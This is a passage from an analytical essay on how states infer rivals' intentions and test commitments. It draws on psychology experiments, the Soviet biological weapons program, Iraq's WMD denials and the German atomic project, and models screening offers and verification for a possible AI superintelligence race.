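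*Quick on the Draw*, a study of American "negativity bias", found that people were quicker to infer deep hostility from hostile acts than good intentions from conciliatory ones. Some of this difference is reasonable because a hostile act can be stronger evidence than a friendly one. As Yoder's argument about rising powers implies, a hostile state often has reason to act friendly for a while, but a friendly state seldom has reason to act hostile. Observers are biased when they go further and give friendly acts no weight.

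### Offers that lose value because a rival made them

*Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (Ross and Stillinger, 1991) gave the name "reactive devaluation" to the tendency to think less of an offer because an opponent made it. In one experiment, researchers asked Americans on the street about a plan for deep cuts in US and Soviet nuclear weapons. When the researchers said the plan came from Reagan, 90 percent thought it was even-handed or favored the United States. The figure was 80 percent when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44 percent when they attributed it to Gorbachev.

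Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, tested the idea with real proposals from the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Israeli Jews rated an Israeli government plan less favorably when the researchers said it came from the Palestinians. In another study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs thought less of a Palestinian plan if they believed the other side had written it. The effect also appeared within one side. Jewish hawks, like Arab respondents but unlike Jewish doves, thought a proposal from Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries.

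These judgments are not necessarily irrational. A government usually offers terms that suit it, and if those terms tend to hurt the other side, knowing who made an offer can help the other side spot traps in the wording, especially when the terms are vague. But in another of Ross and Stillinger's studies, Stanford students who wanted their university to sell its investments linked to South Africa tended to think less of whichever of two possible compromises the university was supposedly about to adopt. Distrust of the source cannot explain why their preference changed, because both plans would have come from the university.

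Some people may understand a rival's offer and still reject it because they want the rival to lose. In *Concessions for concessions sake*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Jewish Israelis, approval of a proposed peace settlement depended strongly on whether researchers presented it as a negotiating defeat for the Israelis or the Palestinians, though its outcome stayed the same. Rhetoric that provoked indignation made people want to punish the other side, even if they gained nothing from it.

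### Experiments on people who receive signals

Most theories of signaling assume that the receiver understands the signal as the sender does. Quek (2016) tested this assumption in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* using sunk costs, which the sender pays whatever happens later. Senders behaved largely as the theory predicts, and those with more resolve were more likely to pay. But receivers did not find threats more credible when senders had paid. An observer who doesn't see the link between cost and resolve learns nothing about a rival's resolve from even a well-designed signal.

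Observers seem to judge better when a commitment ties the sender's hands, meaning the sender would be penalized for breaking it. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) asked 1,404 Americans to imagine a foreign country that wanted the United States to leave a military base in a neighboring state. Some read that the country's leader had threatened to remove the base by force. They were more likely than the others to expect an attack, by about 22 percentage points if the country was a democracy and 24 if it was a dictatorship. All respondents then learned that the country had done nothing. The share who thought the leader's own people would approve was 28.6 points lower when the leader had made a threat.

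The respondents didn't think that democratic leaders would face a larger penalty than dictators, although many theorists do. The result is also weaker evidence than it may seem about why threats are believable, because people may take a threat seriously out of fear that the leader means it, or because the country's international reputation is at stake, without considering its voters. These respondents also had a short, clear description of the dispute. Historians whom Takei and colleagues cite say that Khrushchev gave little attention to American domestic politics during the Cuban missile crisis, even though Kennedy had announced the blockade on television.

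Professional experience may not remove these differences. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* reports a survey experiment on members of the Israeli parliament. Both tied hands and sunk costs affected how resolved the members thought a foreign leader was, but some found the signals much more credible than others. These differences depended on the members' general outlook on foreign policy, and years of military or political experience did not explain them.

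*Price of Peace*, by Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, found in experiments on the American public that costly signals of peaceful aims moved doves, who needed the least reassurance, more than hawks. The signals therefore drove the two groups further apart. A government that makes a sacrifice to win over a rival's hawks may mostly persuade the rival's doves.

Indirect evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion. Equipment that makes fuel for nuclear power plants can also make material for bombs, so other governments must guess what a country with this equipment wants. In the conference paper *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, Fuhrmann (2015) examined three signals that should help them: a public statement that the country intends to build a bomb, membership in the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and heavy investment in nuclear power. He could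 not observe what governments believed, so he counted how often neighbors and major powers started military disputes with such countries between 1945 and 2000.

In simple comparisons, all three signals worked as expected. Disputes were about twice as common after a leader had talked of building a bomb, about 40 percent less common for treaty members, and nearly 30 percent less common for countries with large power programs. Once Fuhrmann controlled for military strength, past conflict and other factors, none of the three effects was statistically distinguishable from zero. But countries led by former rebels were three times as likely to face a dispute in the simple comparison, and that effect remained significant after the controls.

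Fuhrmann suggests that governments use a leader's past as a shortcut, because a former rebel resembles their idea of someone who would break the rules. But former rebels are more aggressive on average, so the shortcut is partly sound. Disputes are also a rough measure of what governments believe, because a government may be sure that its neighbor wants a bomb and still leave it alone for fear of a war.

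### Telling bias from caution

A defender of Weinberger could say that he was careful and had good reasons for distrust. Under Bayes's rule, an observer who starts very doubtful should remain doubtful after one friendly act, even if the rival sacrificed something to do it.

Strong doubts can justify changing one's mind slowly, but not refusing to change it at all. Suppose Weinberger had put the chance that Soviet aims had really changed at 5 percent, and thought a changed leadership was three times as likely as an unchanged one to take each of three steps: accepting the missile treaty, leaving Afghanistan and reforming at home. If the steps were independent, the three together should have raised his estimate to about 59 percent. The intelligence analysts could have answered that they were not independent, because a Soviet leadership with its old aims and a failing economy might have taken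 all three to gain time. The dispute then depends on what a deceptive leadership would have done. Bias can most easily pass for judgment on this question, because an observer can explain away any friendly act by deciding afterwards that a hostile rival would have done the same.

One way to check an assessment is to ask what the observer would have concluded from the opposite act. Before the evidence arrives, an observer's estimate should equal the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a rival is sincere, and that the rival is equally likely to accept or refuse a treaty. If a refusal would lower the estimate to 10 percent, an acceptance must raise it to 30 percent. If the official was instead 90 percent sure that the rival would accept, an acceptance should raise the estimate only to about 21 percent.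 An official who would have lowered the estimate after a refusal but doesn't raise it after a surprising acceptance is reasoning badly, whatever the starting estimate. Dulles's image of the Soviet Union, as Holsti described it, has this fault.

Observers can also say in advance what would change their minds. In 1937 Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, wrote that he would not believe Germany had aggressive intentions toward Britain unless it went back on the 1935 agreement limiting the size of its navy. Setting a test was open-minded, but this one was poor because an aggressive Germany could easily keep the agreement while it expanded on land. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, the month after he took Prague. A useful test requires something that a hostile rival would find hard to do early on.

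The researchers' method of changing an offer's supposed author can help separate the two explanations, provided that people also get time to study the terms. Someone who uses the source as a clue to hidden traps should rely on it less once independent experts have explained what each clause would do. If a rival's offer still looks much worse than the same offer from a neutral party, caution is no longer a good explanation.

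Policy alone is a poor guide to whether leaders are biased. A vulnerable government, like Austria's after the Napoleonic Wars, may reasonably arm against a rival that it thinks is probably sincere. Judging whether its officials misread the evidence requires knowing how likely they thought the rival was to be sincere and how that estimate changed. Yarhi-Milo proposes comparing people who began with the same beliefs and the same uncertainty, since they should respond alike to the same signal if they follow Bayes's rule. This comparison is hard to make because archives rarely contain such pairs and politicians rarely write down probabilities.

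Being right about a rival is also a weak test of judgment because, as Jervis noted, people who are right often differ from those who are wrong more in their expectations than in their skill at weighing evidence. Vansittart and Weinberger both began as hawks and interpreted later events accordingly. Vansittart was right about Hitler, but Weinberger's suspicions of Gorbachev fit badly with what happened in 1989, when Moscow gave up its Eastern European allies without using force.

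## What happened when states misjudged each other's aims in the past?

Weinberger misjudged what Gorbachev wanted in Europe, but he would have been right to distrust him about biological weapons. From 1975 the Soviet Union ran a biological weapons program in breach of a treaty it had ratified, and Gorbachev denied its existence to Western leaders. Outsiders later learned enough about the Soviet program, Iraq's weapons, and Germany's wartime atomic research to compare what observers had believed with the truth.

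### The Soviet biological weapons program

In November 1969 the United States announced that it was giving up biological weapons. Britain, which had also ended its program, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Soviet Union at first opposed the idea but changed its position in 1971. On April 10, 1972, it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), a testimony to the US Congress, notes that the British draft had also banned research and provided for on-site inspections. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions.

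By accepting this text, Western governments relied on Moscow's word. The United States had already decided to destroy its own weapons, so the treaty required little more of it. This may have made inspections seem less important.

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons program, which grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production sites. At least seven or eight of these were reserve plants that together could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents and were using molecular genetics to look for germs that could resist antibiotics and overcome vaccines. The Federation of American Scientists, in *The History of the Soviet Biological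 Weapons Program*, describes the program as by far the largest that any nation has undertaken.

The secret held until October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. The American and British governments asked Moscow in March 1990 to end the program, and their officials raised it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo documents show that Gorbachev knew about the program while he was denying it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted under American pressure in 1992 that the program had existed. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officials in charge, but left them in their posts. In September 1992 Russia agreed to open its military biological sites, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Leitenberg reported in 2014 that the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

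This evidence shows that the promise was false, but it shows much less about the objective behind it. Leitenberg asks what Soviet leaders meant to do with the weapons, and against whom. He concludes that the targets would have been in Europe and China, because Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States except Alaska.

Soviet leaders might also have believed that the Americans were cheating. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After the 1969 announcement they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its weapons program. The National Security Council found out in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. If Soviet leaders acted on this story, they expanded their program partly because they distrusted a sincere American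 promise. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to expand. The Central Committee papers available to him never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992 and so are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

Keeping the inspection clause in 1972 and seeing whether Moscow would sign would have been a better test. Suppose an observer thought there was an even chance that the Soviet Union would comply. If honest and dishonest governments are equally likely to sign a treaty without inspections, a signature leaves that estimate at 50 percent. Suppose also that half of honest but secretive governments would accept inspections, but only 5 percent of dishonest ones would. Acceptance would then raise the estimate to 91 percent, and refusal would lower it to 34 percent. A refusal would have given Western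 governments reason to keep working on defenses and to look harder for violations, though it would not have proved that Moscow was cheating.

Outsiders later gained access to some of the sites when the United States and the European Union paid to convert the program's civilian and agricultural laboratories, and they could see that these laboratories had switched to legitimate work.

Gorbachev's denials also show the danger of judging a leader's sincerity in general. Within a few years, he signed the missile treaty, withdrew from Afghanistan and lied about biological weapons. He may not have been able to end the biological weapons program even if he wanted to, because Soviet military officials habitually lied to him and he depended on hard-liners by 1991. An observer who took his record on missiles as evidence about biological weapons would have believed his false denials.

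### Iraq's denials

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometers. It tied the end of economic sanctions to disarmament. By 1998 Iraqi officials were saying the country had no such weapons left, and in December 2002 the government repeated this in a formal declaration. The United States did not believe it and led an invasion in March 2003.

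American officials had good reasons to be suspicious of Iraq. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that its nuclear program was much larger than outsiders had thought. Iraq then tended to admit only what inspectors could already prove, a pattern US officials called "cheat and retreat". Pauly (2025) recounts in *Sanctions with Inspectors* that President George W. Bush also wondered why a leader with nothing to hide would accept a war he was almost certain to lose.

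The evidence was also old. A review published by the CIA found that prewar analysis relied heavily on information from before the inspectors left in late 1998.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country, interviewed captured officials and studied seized documents. It found no evidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003, though it could not rule out small remnants of no military importance. In *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), the group concluded that Iraq's capability had been "essentially destroyed in 1991". Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons that year, along with records that could have proved it, so it could not show convincingly that its later denials were true.

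In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors. Iraqi officials quickly gathered hidden documents, put them in a henhouse on Kamil's farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. The documents showed more work on biological weapons than the UN had suspected, and Western analysts took them as proof that Iraq was a skilled deceiver. CIA analysts who reviewed the episode after the 2003 war called the handover "a genuine attempt to come clean".

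The analysts had reason to think Iraq was good at concealment, because inspectors had missed important parts of its weapons program for four years. But the documents Iraq handed over were almost no evidence of whether any weapons were left, because a government would have handed over whatever Kamil could reveal whether or not it still had weapons.

Some of Iraq's concealment also had nothing to do with existing weapons, although from outside it looked much like hiding forbidden ones. In July 1998 inspectors found an air force document on the use of chemical munitions in the war with Iran, and Iraqi officials snatched it back. Iraq's chief liaison with the inspectors later said the leadership feared Iran would use such papers to claim reparations. Saddam also worried that inspectors could pinpoint his location for American bombers. Abd-al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister in charge of military industry,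 told his managers to hide documents so inspectors would not discover illicit purchases of conventional arms.

### Did Saddam want others to believe he was armed?

The Iraq Survey Group thought that Saddam had deliberately left some doubt about whether Iraq still had chemical weapons. Iraq's leaders believed that these weapons had saved them in their eight-year war with Iran. According to the Survey Group, Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had them and feared that inspections would expose his weakness. To get the sanctions lifted, however, he had to persuade the UN that he had none. Saddam told an FBI interrogator in June 2004 that the threat from Iran was "the major factor" in his refusal to let inspectors return, The Spokesman-Review reported.

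Scholars dispute the claim that Iraq was bluffing to deter Iran. Pauly examined Iraqi records, including recordings of Saddam's meetings with his advisers, and found no new evidence for it. He thinks Iraqi leaders feared that every new admission would anger the United States and bring more punishment. In a recorded meeting in August 1991, Saddam complained that he had given up his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues that Iraq's leaders were trapped, because the sanctions would stay in place whether they revealed more or kept denying. They also struggled to control their subordinates, some of whom feared that disclosures would anger Saddam even when he had authorized them.

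The interrogations and the recordings both have weaknesses as evidence. Saddam and his officials spoke to interrogators after their defeat, when many faced prosecution, and claiming to have bluffed a dangerous neighbor is more flattering than admitting to have mismanaged one's own bureaucracy. A former aide told the Survey Group that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy, so its absence from the recordings is only weak evidence against a bluff. Saddam could have had both motives. Fear of punishment may explain what Iraq hid in the early 1990s, and fear of Iran may have made him less eager to clear up the doubts afterwards.

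The bluff, if it was one, confused Saddam's own side. Before December 2002 he told his generals to leave the rest to him because he had "something in his hand". When he then told them that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, their morale collapsed. Even Huwaysh, an Iraqi minister, began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden something, because he could not see why Bush would be so certain without proof. American confidence in fact rested on old evidence.

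Iraq's denial was true about what it possessed, but the Survey Group also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. Arms Control Today reported that Bush cited this finding in October 2004 to defend the invasion. The Survey Group found no written plan, though, and based its conclusion largely on what Saddam's lieutenants understood him to want. An observer could therefore have judged Saddam's objective correctly while mistakenly believing that he had the weapons.

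### What a better test of Iraq would have shown

Inspectors returned in November 2002 and completed 731 inspections at 411 sites before leaving in March 2003. Saddam ordered his officers to cooperate completely, and Iraq began destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range. In February 2003 Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, reported no evidence of remaining weapons. The Survey Group later confirmed his assessment, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Report, Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2004).

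How much that result should have counted depended on how likely inspectors were to find weapons if Iraq had them. Suppose an analyst was 90 percent sure that Iraq was armed. If the inspectors had a 60 percent chance of finding evidence of existing weapons, their failure to find any should have lowered the analyst's estimate to 78 percent. If they had a 90 percent chance, it should have fallen to 47 percent. Analysts who remembered what inspectors had missed before 1995 could reasonably assume the 60 percent chance, but the inspections should still have made them less sure. A few more months of searching without success would have lowered the estimate further.

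An internal CIA review from 2006, which the National Security Archive (2012) obtained, blamed analysts for failing to look at events "through an Iraqi prism". This is sound advice, but it is easier to follow in hindsight. The WMD Commission, the presidential commission on the intelligence failure, called hindsight an "occupational hazard" of such inquiries and noted how hard it is to steal secrets from a closed dictatorship. Analysts in 2002 could hardly have proved that Iraq was unarmed, but they could have reported how little recent evidence they had.

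Better intelligence might not have prevented the Iraq War. In *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, Stieb (2023) divides historians into two schools. The security school thinks the Bush administration mainly feared Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists, while the hegemony school thinks it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the hegemony school is right, the mistake about weapons helped justify the war more than it caused it. Pauly thinks that by late 2002 Saddam could have done nothing to avoid an invasion.

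Iraqi leaders had to judge an American commitment too, since the UN had linked disarmament to the end of sanctions. They came to believe that compliance would never end the sanctions. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress made it American policy to seek Saddam's removal. Saddam read his rival fairly well on this point, but he badly misjudged the risk of invasion. He thought the United States would not invade, partly because he believed it already had what it wanted in the Gulf.

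### The German atomic bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938. Allied scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and the United States began the Manhattan Project to build its own. Germany had made no promise about atomic weapons, so the Allies had to infer its aims from its scientists, its uranium and its head start in fission research.

According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research but never turned it into an industrial program. The Allies remained afraid, largely because the Nobel laureate Werner Heisenberg was working for the Nazis. Houghton writes in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence that Americans had believed the German project was well ahead of their own.

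Leslie Groves, the general who directed the Manhattan Project, sent a team called the Alsos mission to follow the Allied armies across Europe and find out whether Germany had an atomic bomb or was close to building one. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its agents searched laboratories and homes and pulled unburned scraps of scientific papers from a stove chimney, as The Concord Review (2023) recounts. Their main target, Heisenberg's close collaborator Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, was away in Germany, but he had left his calculations and letters behind. From these documents, the mission's chief scientist, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon.

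Goudsmit, quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, later wrote that the evidence came eight months before the first American test. Fear of being second had helped to start the project, but the United States continued it after that danger had passed, finished the bomb, and used it against Japan in August 1945.

The Allies had mistaken German atomic research for a race to build a bomb. They were wrong about Germany's intention more than its objective, since German leaders might still have liked to have a bomb but had stopped planning to build one during the war. Having Heisenberg and a supply of uranium was not good evidence of a race, because a country with both would probably have done some atomic research anyway. The absence of the enormous factories needed for a wartime bomb was much better evidence that there was no race, but it was difficult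 to see from outside. Goudsmit thought his mission succeeded only because it reached the sites before anyone could remove or tamper with the documents.

The Allied decision to race for an atomic bomb may have been reasonable even though the belief that Germany was racing was wrong. As with trusting a promise, the right choice depended on how bad the possible losses were as well as how likely they were. If a German bomb would have been 50 times as bad for the Allies as an unnecessary project, they should have raced even at a 2 percent chance that Germany was racing. This calculation leaves out the dangers that atomic weapons brought after the war, which are much harder to estimate.

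### What such cases cannot show

These three cases are famous because the observers' errors were large, so they are almost no help in estimating how often governments misjudge each other. Suppose governments make 100 such judgments and get ten wrong. If historians study eight of the errors and nine of the 90 correct judgments, nearly half of the cases they study will be errors, compared with a tenth of all the judgments.

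Correct judgments leave fewer records than mistaken ones, because no commission investigates why a government trusted a neighbor that kept its word. If a government arms against a suspected aggressor and no attack follows, historians may be unable to tell whether the arms deterred an attack or none was planned.

Looking only at errors is also a poor way to learn what causes them. Western officials were right to distrust Soviet denials in 1990, though the Iraq case alone might suggest that analysts should not hold a government's past lies against it. To find out how much past lies reveal about whether a new denial is true, a researcher would need a sample of true and false denials, chosen without regard to whether observers believed them.

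It is also easier to learn the truth about governments that collapse or lose wars. Allied agents searched German laboratories as the Nazi state fell, and the Survey Group could question Saddam's ministers because they were prisoners. Leitenberg relied on party documents and interviews that became available only after the Soviet Union broke up. Governments that survive usually keep their secrets, and they may differ from the ones that fell. Russia still says it has no biological weapons, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, and Western officials still doubt it.

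The same intelligence agencies can look good or bad depending on which case a historian picks. American intelligence correctly assessed the German atomic bomb project in 1944, but Houghton points out that it then expected the Soviet Union to have a bomb no earlier than 1953, and was wrong by almost four years.

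## How can a stated commitment be tested?

A government that has just received a promise can test it by looking for situations in which an honest rival and a dishonest one would probably act differently, and sometimes by creating one. It has less evidence than historians, who learned what Soviet and Iraqi leaders had been doing from archives, prisoners and defectors. That evidence usually came too late to help anyone who had to decide whether to believe those leaders.

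### Offers that separate rivals

A screening offer is a proposal designed so that rivals with different aims will respond differently. The table applies this idea to the race for a decisive technology. It shows what the win, blocking and restraint types can each expect from racing, with a 50 or 20 percent chance of coming first, and from two versions of a deal under which both countries stop.

| Type | Race, 50% chance | Race, 20% chance | Verified deal | Verified deal that costs 5 to join |
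|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 5 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| Blocking | 3 | 1.2 | 6 | 1 |
| Restraint | 1.5 | 0.6 | 10 | 5 |

Suppose the rival has a 50 percent chance of winning the race, and the deal comes with inspections that would catch any cheating. The win type refuses because racing is worth 5 to it and mutual restraint only 4. The blocking and restraint types both accept. The observer can therefore recognize the win type by its refusal, but can't tell the other two apart.

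Requiring a sacrifice to join shows whether a rival is the restraint type or the blocking type. If joining means giving up 5, the restraint type still joins, because it ends up with 5 instead of the 1.5 it would get by refusing. The blocking type refuses, because joining would leave it with 1 instead of 3. Any sacrifice between 3 and 8.5 would have the same effect. In practice, the sacrifice might be scrapping equipment that has other uses.

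Without inspections, all three types sign the offer, so a signature doesn't help identify the rival's type. A win type can sign, let the other country stop and continue in secret, which is worth 10 to it. The other two types also gain if the other country stops, and all three can resume racing if it doesn't.

The rival's answer also depends on its chance of coming first. If that chance is 20 percent, the win type accepts the verified deal, because the deal is worth 4 to it and racing is worth 2. All three types then accept, so support for a pause from an actor that is behind is weak evidence of its aims. An entry cost of 3 would make the offer a useful test again, because the win type would refuse and the other two would accept. The right cost is hard to choose, since it depends on the rival's own estimate of its chances, which may be wrong or secret.

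In practice, rivals' answers never separate the types this neatly. Suppose 60 percent of restraint types, 15 percent of blocking types and 5 percent of win types would accept the costly offer, and an observer initially thinks the three types are equally likely. If the rival accepts, the observer should be 75 percent sure it is the restraint type. If it refuses, the observer should lower the probability of that type from 33 to 18 percent. Observers should interpret refusals cautiously, because an honest government may have its own reasons for staying out. During the Cold War, many analysts took Argentina's refusal to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a sign that it had a weapons program. Fuhrmann notes that this inference is now seriously disputed.

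A rival's acceptance of an offer should count only once the rival begins to act on it. Russia, for example, did not keep its 1992 agreement on its biological sites. The offer must also be sincere, because a rival that expects it to be withdrawn upon acceptance can say yes at no risk, and its answer then reveals little about its intentions. The rival must also understand what it is being asked to give up. CSET recommends that governments rehearse signals in tabletop exercises and discuss them directly with competitors to find out whether the two sides make the same assumptions.

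### What verification can and cannot show

That example relied mostly on inspections. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against a race between the United States and China to build artificial superintelligence, an AI system that would far exceed human performance at nearly all mental tasks. They distinguish verification from commitment devices, such as public pledges, which change what a side would gain by cheating. Verification leaves those gains unchanged but lets each side see what the other is doing, so neither can expect to cheat while the other holds back. They doubt that any realistic commitment device would be strong enough when a state believes its survival is at stake.

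In one model, the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. Both get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state therefore does better to hold back whenever it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is greater than one in nine, so even modest reassurance would be enough. But these payoffs assume that both states prefer mutual restraint, which an observer unsure of the rival's preferences can't take for granted.

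Verification can also restrain a win type. Suppose a win type has joined the deal and would have a 20 percent chance of coming first if the race resumed. Leading is worth 10 to it, and keeping the deal is worth 4. If it cheats undetected, it is sure to lead. If inspectors catch it, the race resumes, which is worth 2. Cheating is therefore the better choice only if the chance of being caught is below 75 percent. At 90 percent, cheating is worth only 2.8, so the win type keeps its promise. It still wants to win, but its compliance is enough for a neighbor that only needs the race to stay stopped.

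The deal holds only while the conditions supporting it remain in place. If secret work had already raised the cheater's chance of winning to 40 percent by the time inspectors caught it, cheating would be worth 4, as much as keeping the deal, even if inspectors were certain to catch it. If something else, such as a scientific breakthrough, raised its chance in an open race above 40 percent, it would do better to leave the deal openly. Years of clean inspection reports are therefore good evidence that a rival has complied, but poor evidence that it would comply without inspectors.

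A government can often test a commitment by checking whether its rival complies, without knowing the rival's private aims. According to Fuhrmann, many observers in Moscow and Washington were very anxious about West Germany's nuclear aims until it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, and then considered the question settled. The treaty obliges most members to accept inspections, so outsiders had less need to know what each West German politician privately wanted. But joining the treaty does not guarantee compliance, as North Korea showed by joining and then cheating.

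Inspections are also hard to agree on. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare, even though arms are expensive, because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. An inspector checking that an army lacks one weapon may learn which others it has. In the technology race, a restraint type that expected inspections to expose secrets worth 9 to it would get only 1 from the verified deal and would refuse it, as a win type does.

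Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the problem depends on the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, and they see more secrets when the technology is used throughout a country's economy and army. By this reasoning, Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI in general to fail. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because they think a project to build it would look different from most civilian AI work and could use computers separate from the military's. The claim that it would look different is a weak point in their argument, because a developer can train a very capable general-purpose system with much the same equipment and methods as an ordinary commercial one, so inspectors might struggle to tell the two apart.

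### Small reciprocal steps

Rivals that cannot agree on a large deal can begin with a small exchange. One side makes a limited concession and says publicly what it expects in return. If the rival matches it, the first side makes another concession of about the same size. If the rival does not, the first side stops, having lost little.

Suppose two states have ten missile batteries each. A state that scraps all ten at once loses 90 if its rival keeps its own and gains 10 if both scrap them, so the move is worthwhile only if the state is more than 90 percent sure that the rival is honest. If the two scrap one battery at a time, the state can lose at most 9 on the first exchange, and it still gains the full 10 in the end if the rival is honest. If dishonest rivals always cheated on the first exchange, starting would be worthwhile once the state was more than about 47 percent sure of the rival's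 honesty.

The exchanges also provide evidence of a rival's honesty if some dishonest rivals cheat early. If half of the dishonest rivals still in the deal cheated at each step, an observer who began 50 percent sure that a rival was honest would be 67 percent sure after it matched one step, 80 percent after two and 94 percent after four.

This reasoning fails against a patient cheater, which will match every step until the last, so its matched steps are no evidence of sincerity. Kydd's sequence of treaties fails against a state waiting to grow stronger for the same reason. The steps still limit the damage. The victim gains 9 from the earlier exchanges and loses 9 in the last, so it ends where it started. This protection depends on the steps being equal. If the last battery guards the capital and the victim would lose 50 without it, a patient cheater has a reason to wait.

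Reciprocal steps can also fail even when both governments would have continued them. If one side makes a concession and the other dismisses it as a trick, the first may conclude that concessions are pointless. Saddam, for example, complained in 1991 that disarming had gained Iraq nothing. A government that uses this method should decide in advance what it will give in return for each step, and tell the rival.

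### Promises kept and broken

A rival's record of keeping its promises is the easiest evidence to collect, and governments use it. Fuhrmann cites research showing that states that break alliance treaties have a harder time finding allies later. But a good record proves little if the promises were easy to keep, as most are.

Suppose that sincere rivals keep 95 percent of their easy promises and insincere rivals keep 90 percent, while sincere rivals keep 80 percent of promises that require sacrifice and insincere rivals keep 20 percent. If the promises are independent, an observer who is 30 percent sure that a rival is sincere should become about 40 percent sure after it keeps eight easy promises, or about 87 percent sure if it instead keeps two that require sacrifice. Breaking one promise that requires sacrifice would cancel the evidence from keeping another.

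To test a commitment against a rival's record, an observer first lists all the promises the rival made on related matters, including forgotten ones. The observer then notes what the rival would have gained by breaking each promise at the time, and gives weight mainly to those where the temptation was strong.

The rival chooses what to promise, and this problem is harder to solve. A government that promises only what it already intended to do will have a perfect record, but it may still break the first promise that conflicts with its aims. A record can also mislead when it concerns a different issue, as Gorbachev's did, or is out of date, as Iraq's was by 2002. It is weaker evidence once new leaders have taken over or the temptation to break a promise has grown.

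### Conduct under strain or out of sight

The most useful evidence in a rival's record comes from times when a promise suddenly became much harder to keep. RENAMO in Mozambique and UNITA in Angola both lost elections, and only RENAMO then kept the peace. Before the votes, an observer would have struggled to tell which movement would keep its word.

An observer can prepare to test a promise by asking what would make it hard to keep and when that is likely to happen. But waiting for that moment can be ruinous, as it was in Angola, and a vulnerable state may be unable to wait. The result can also be unfair to a sincere rival, because almost anyone will break a promise under enough pressure.

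What a rival does when it thinks nobody is watching is also good evidence, since it then has no reason to pretend. Britain learned more about Soviet biological weapons from the 1989 defector than from 17 years of public statements. Observers can look for such evidence in internal orders, purchases, a government's private instructions to its negotiators, and the accounts of people who have left. At an AI company, an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with employee-like access) may see some of it as it happens.

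A rival may know which private channels its opponents trust and plant false reports there, as the Americans did when they used a double agent to mislead Moscow. A rival may also hide honest conduct so well that its opponents miss it, as Iraq did when it disarmed in secret.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

An observer can weigh the evidence gathered in these ways using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a procedure designed by Richards Heuer, a veteran of the Central Intelligence Agency. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) warns analysts against the usual habit of picking the most likely answer and then checking whether the evidence supports it, because most evidence that supports one explanation also supports others.

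The procedure has eight steps. First, the analyst lists every reasonable hypothesis, preferably with colleagues of different backgrounds. Second, the analyst lists the evidence and arguments, including assumptions about the rival and any expected evidence that is missing. Third, the analyst makes a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, and marks, one row at a time, whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. Fourth, the analyst rewords or adds hypotheses and removes evidence that does not help to choose between them. Fifth, the analyst tries to disprove each hypothesis rather than prove it, and ranks the one with the least evidence against it as most likely. The last three steps are to check whether the result depends on a few doubtful items, to report the likelihood of all the hypotheses, and to name future events that would show the conclusion to be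 wrong.

Applied to a country with an even chance of winning the technology race, the table might look like this.

| Evidence | Win | Blocking | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| It calls on its rival to stop | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| It keeps racing while there is no deal | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| It accepts a free verified deal | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
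| It refuses a verified deal that costs 5 | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |

The top two rows don't help distinguish between the types, so the analyst can drop them. Only the blocking type is consistent with the other two rows. An observer who asked only whether the country sincerely wanted a halt might never have considered that type.

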